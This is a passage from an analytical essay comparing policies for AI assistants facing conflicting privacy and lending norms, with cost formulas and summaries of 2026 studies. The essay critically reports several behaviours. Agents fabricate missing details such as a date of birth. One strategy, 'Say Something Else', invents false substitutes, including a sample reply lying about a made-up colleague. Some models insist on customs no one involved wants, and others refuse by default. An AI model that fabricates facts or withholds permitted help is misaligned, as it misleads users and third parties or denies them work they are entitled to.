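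In practice, the developer decides. OpenAI describes a company-wide process that considers what its teams hear from people around the world. Kolt and colleagues object that companies often make such choices opaquely and with too little public input. They want AI systems to treat law as a lower bound, because in a democracy people can see how it is made and hold lawmakers to account. But an agent that works everywhere would again have to choose which country's law to follow. This approach would also give an unaccountable parliament the same standing as one that voters can dismiss.

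The design leaves no action in *M* ∩ *L* when a sharing obligation conflicts with the minimum. For example, a user who manages staff for a Swedish municipality must usually release the salary list on request, but the minimum forbids sharing exact figures without consent. The law alone posed no problem, so the developer created the conflict by adding the minimum. OpenAI tells its models to do nothing when two root rules conflict, which is sensible for weapons, but in this case doing nothing breaks the law.

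The developer could let any legal duty to disclose override the minimum. The municipality could then release its list, but a government could also get the names of union members by passing a law that requires employers to hand them over. The developer could instead put some sharing obligations into the minimum itself, such as giving people a copy of the data held about them. This would prevent the agent from treating every refusal as safe. But the developer would have to decide which obligations to include, and some country's secrecy law would eventually conflict with one of them.

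### Refuse when the harm is permanent, otherwise ask

A developer could also have the assistant refuse only when a wrong disclosure or loan couldn't be undone, or when it couldn't find out where the people were, and ask the user about everything else. This policy requires less knowledge of customs, but the assistant has to judge whether an action is reversible and whether a question is worth the user's time.

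The strict rule applies to the salary figure because telling the colleague can't be undone. Lending the car is usually reversible, but a crash isn't, so the assistant would ask the user. Refusing can also cause permanent harm. If the cousin needs the car for a wedding on Saturday, lending it on Sunday won't help. A developer who looks for permanent harm only in what the agent does will overlook the harm caused by refusing.

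The break-even calculation can be extended to include asking. As before, *p* is the chance that a prohibition applies, *V* the cost of breaking it and *R* the cost of wrongly withholding. Let *A* be the cost of asking, which covers both the interruption and the delay. If the user always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

- **Act:** *pV*
- **Withhold:** (1 − *p*)*R*
- **Ask:** *A*

The assistant should ask when *A* is below both of the other costs, which means when

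*A* / *V* < *p* < 1 − *A* / *R*.

Below that range it should go ahead, and above it the assistant should withhold. If *R* is 1 and *A* is 0.2, the ranges are:

| *V* | Act | Ask | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* below 20% | 20% to 80% | above 80% |
| 10 | *p* below 2% | 2% to 80% | above 80% |
| 99 | *p* below 0.2% | 0.2% to 80% | above 80% |

An assistant with *V* at 99 that can't ask should refuse whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. If it can ask, it should replace most of those refusals with questions. The top row also shows that an unknown location isn't always a good reason to refuse. If the assistant has no idea which custom governs the car, *p* may be near one half, and it should ask.

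*A* will differ between requests. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that a model estimate how much each possible question would improve the outcome and weigh this against the user's time and effort. Asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level works less well, because a level that suits one kind of task often doesn't suit another.

Users also make mistakes. *CAPTURE* (2026) models a question as having a fixed cost and some chance of producing a wrong answer. If *e* is that chance, the expected cost of asking becomes

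*A* + *e*[*pV* + (1 − *p*)*R*].

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent and users give the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. For the car, with *V* and *R* both 1, the expected loss is 0.3 from acting, 0.7 from withholding and 0.25 from asking, so asking is still slightly better than acting. For the salary figure, with *V* at 99, the expected loss is 0.7 from withholding and 1.72 from asking. The assistant should therefore refuse without asking, unless users are wrong less than about 1.6 per cent of the time.

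If people learn to click through requests, as Jenkins and colleagues expect and OpenAI's Model Spec warns, *e* will rise with the number of questions.

An agent can ask fewer questions by looking for the answers first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares a policy of always asking with others in which the agent searches before asking a person. The staff directory may show where the third employee works, and the user's calendar shows whether the car is free.

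*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent may act only if, for each assumption behind the action, the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. The assistant could therefore unlock the car if it messaged the user immediately and the user could still call the cousin back. Telling the user after sending the salary figure wouldn't meet the standard. The paper cites a similar principle in American agency law, under which an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

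Current models may not ask when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests. In one, ten models asked too few clarifying questions, especially late in a conversation. In another, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. If the insurer wanted the cousin's date of birth, such an agent might make one up.

A more basic problem with asking the user is that the user can't waive someone else's rights. The user can let the cousin take the car, but can't release the driver from the insurer's conditions. In the salary case, the claim to confidentiality belongs to the third employee, so the user's "yes" doesn't remove the duty to respect it. The assistant would have to ask that employee, which would reveal that a colleague had been asking about their pay.

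The user's wishes do matter when they conflict only with custom. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested such conflicts with a framework called PACT. In one scenario, the model has to choose between the Indian custom of waiting for the host before eating and the guest's preference to start while the food is hot.

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini followed the preference most often. Mistral-7B almost always followed the custom, even when both people preferred to ignore it. If custom in the user's city required a formal request for the car and neither the user nor the cousin cared, an assistant built on that model would probably insist on the request anyway, which would benefit no third party.

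The researchers also put such scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. So an assistant that looks up "the local norm" may find a rule that many locals would dispute, which is a reason to ask the people involved.

But the assistant would need to recognise which customs people dispute. Borah and colleagues compared how much models' answers varied on each scenario with how much people disagreed about it. The highest correlation was 0.24, so a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should ask.

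### Give a partial answer

The assistant could also grant part of a request. For example, it could tell the colleague that the third employee earns between €50,000 and €60,000, or lend the cousin the car for Saturday only. To choose a suitable part, it needs to know what the other person is trying to do and what they already know.

Sharing a salary band breaks fewer of the invented pay rules than sharing an exact figure, but it isn't a safe compromise everywhere, because the "averages only" country also forbids bands.

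Bands also did badly in a test. *Say Something Else* compares three ways an agent can protect a private fact when writing a message for its user: leaving the fact out, replacing it with a broader category, or inventing a substitute. Seven models wrote replies in 792 scenarios. Another model played the recipient, sending two ordinary follow-up messages and then trying to guess the private facts from the whole conversation.

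An exact guess counted as 1 and a correct category as 0.5. The combined score multiplies the protection in each conversation by the usefulness of the replies. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Strategy | Leakage | Usefulness | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
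| Broader category | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Invented substitute | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

The broader category had the lowest combined score, below no protection. It reduced leakage a little but made the replies much less useful. Follow-up messages also hurt this strategy the most. Vague replies sounded evasive, which invited more questions, and the agents tended to give answers closer to the truth as the conversation went on.

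The same could happen to a salary band. If the assistant answers yes-or-no questions about a band €10,000 wide, each answer can halve it, so four answers can narrow it to €625. To prevent this, the assistant would have to use fixed bands and refuse to narrow them.

The score treats a correct category as half a leak, which is too harsh for pay bands in a country that permits sharing them, because sending one there leaks nothing. The scenarios also come from American privacy norms and concern the user's own secrets, so the ranking may not hold for a third employee's information in another country.

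Inventing a substitute scored best, but for the salary request it would mean giving the colleague a false figure, which they might rely on when negotiating a raise. *Say Something Else* limits invention to facts about the user and defends it as ordinary discretion, provided the recipient still learns what they need to act. One of its sample replies exceeds that limit by lying about somebody else: an employee tells a partner that a different, made-up colleague caused a confidentiality breach. A developer who wants an honest agent can't use this strategy, even though it leaks less than a vague answer.

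*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) had more success by making the agent plan before it shares anything. PrivacyFlow first rates how sensitive each item is, then records where it came from, whom it concerns and what it was for. It also works out what each recipient could infer by combining the message with what they already know. For example, "medical hardship" looks vague, but a hospital that is owed money can check it against the patient's records.

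If the plan is too risky, PrivacyFlow tries four remedies in order. It leaves out what the task doesn't need, then makes details less precise, then masks them, and finally asks the user. It skips the second remedy if the less precise version would itself reveal the secret. When the risk to a third party is high, it blocks the disclosure, however useful it would be.

For the salary request, the assistant would therefore first ask why the colleague needs the figure. If the colleague only wants to know whether the team's budget will cover a new laptop, the assistant can answer without mentioning anyone's pay. If that isn't enough, it would next offer a pay band.

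Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of office and household tasks. Each sensitive item came with a hidden list of the people allowed to know it. Depending on the model, 13.0 to 52.9 per cent of the sequences had no detected leak without PrivacyFlow, and the share rose by 22 to 55 percentage points with it. A simple instruction to protect privacy had almost no effect, and made one of the three models given it leak more often.

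The planning also made agents less useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average usefulness fell only from 0.970 to 0.942, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.902 to 0.716. For Gemini, most new failures were on steps where the agent hadn't leaked anything even without PrivacyFlow, so those failures didn't prevent any leaks. They were mostly incomplete actions, such as messages that left out something the recipient needed. Planning also took almost four times as long.

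The researchers examined 200 steps on which Gemini still leaked information. In about half, it shared more detail than necessary. In one case it gave an exact street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a postcode.

PrivacyFlow consulted the user in 3.1 per cent of steps with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 89.4 per cent with GPT-5.4. If every disclosure approved by the user counts as acceptable, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that protected privacy and remained reasonably useful rises from 69.9 to 98.2 per cent. But another model played the user and approved nearly everything. Approval also wouldn't resolve the third employee's case, for the reason already given. The lists of permitted recipients didn't vary by country, so the test can't show whether PrivacyFlow would distinguish places where pay is public from those where it is confidential.

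Partial answers work less well for possessions. The assistant can divide the use of a car by day, distance or driver. If a custom like kerekere obliges the user to help and the cousin needs to move a bed on Saturday, lending the car for Saturday fulfils the duty. But if the insurer requires drivers to be named on the policy, shortening the loan doesn't help, because a cousin who isn't named would be uninsured for any length of time.

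### The five policies compared

In this table, "wrongful disclosure" also covers lending something that the assistant should have kept.

| Policy | Knowledge needed | Wrongful disclosure | Wrongful withholding | Mutually exclusive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest-everywhere rule | The world's rules, which the developer collects in advance; no locations | Rare, if the agent obeys the rule | Very common, including breaches of sharing obligations | No answer; in practice the agent refuses |
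| Local rule | Everyone's location, which place governs, and the norm there | Common with models that misjudge norms | Occurs when the model assumes a norm that is too strict | Avoids the conflict unless both rules govern the same act |
| Shared minimum with local variation | The same as for the local rule, plus an agreed minimum | Rare for what the minimum covers; otherwise as for the local rule | Occurs when the minimum blocks a sharing obligation | As for the local rule, but the minimum can create new conflicts |
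| Refuse if permanent or unlocatable, otherwise ask | Whether a mistake is reversible, the rough odds, the cost of asking, and who holds the right | Occurs when the user errs or approves something that isn't theirs to approve | Limited to refused cases and late answers | The user can choose which rule to break, but can't satisfy both |
| Partial answer | What the recipient needs, already knows and could infer, and whether the norm allows a partial answer | Less than with a full answer, but follow-up questions increase it | Less than with a refusal, though replies may omit something necessary | No help, because no answer satisfies both rules |
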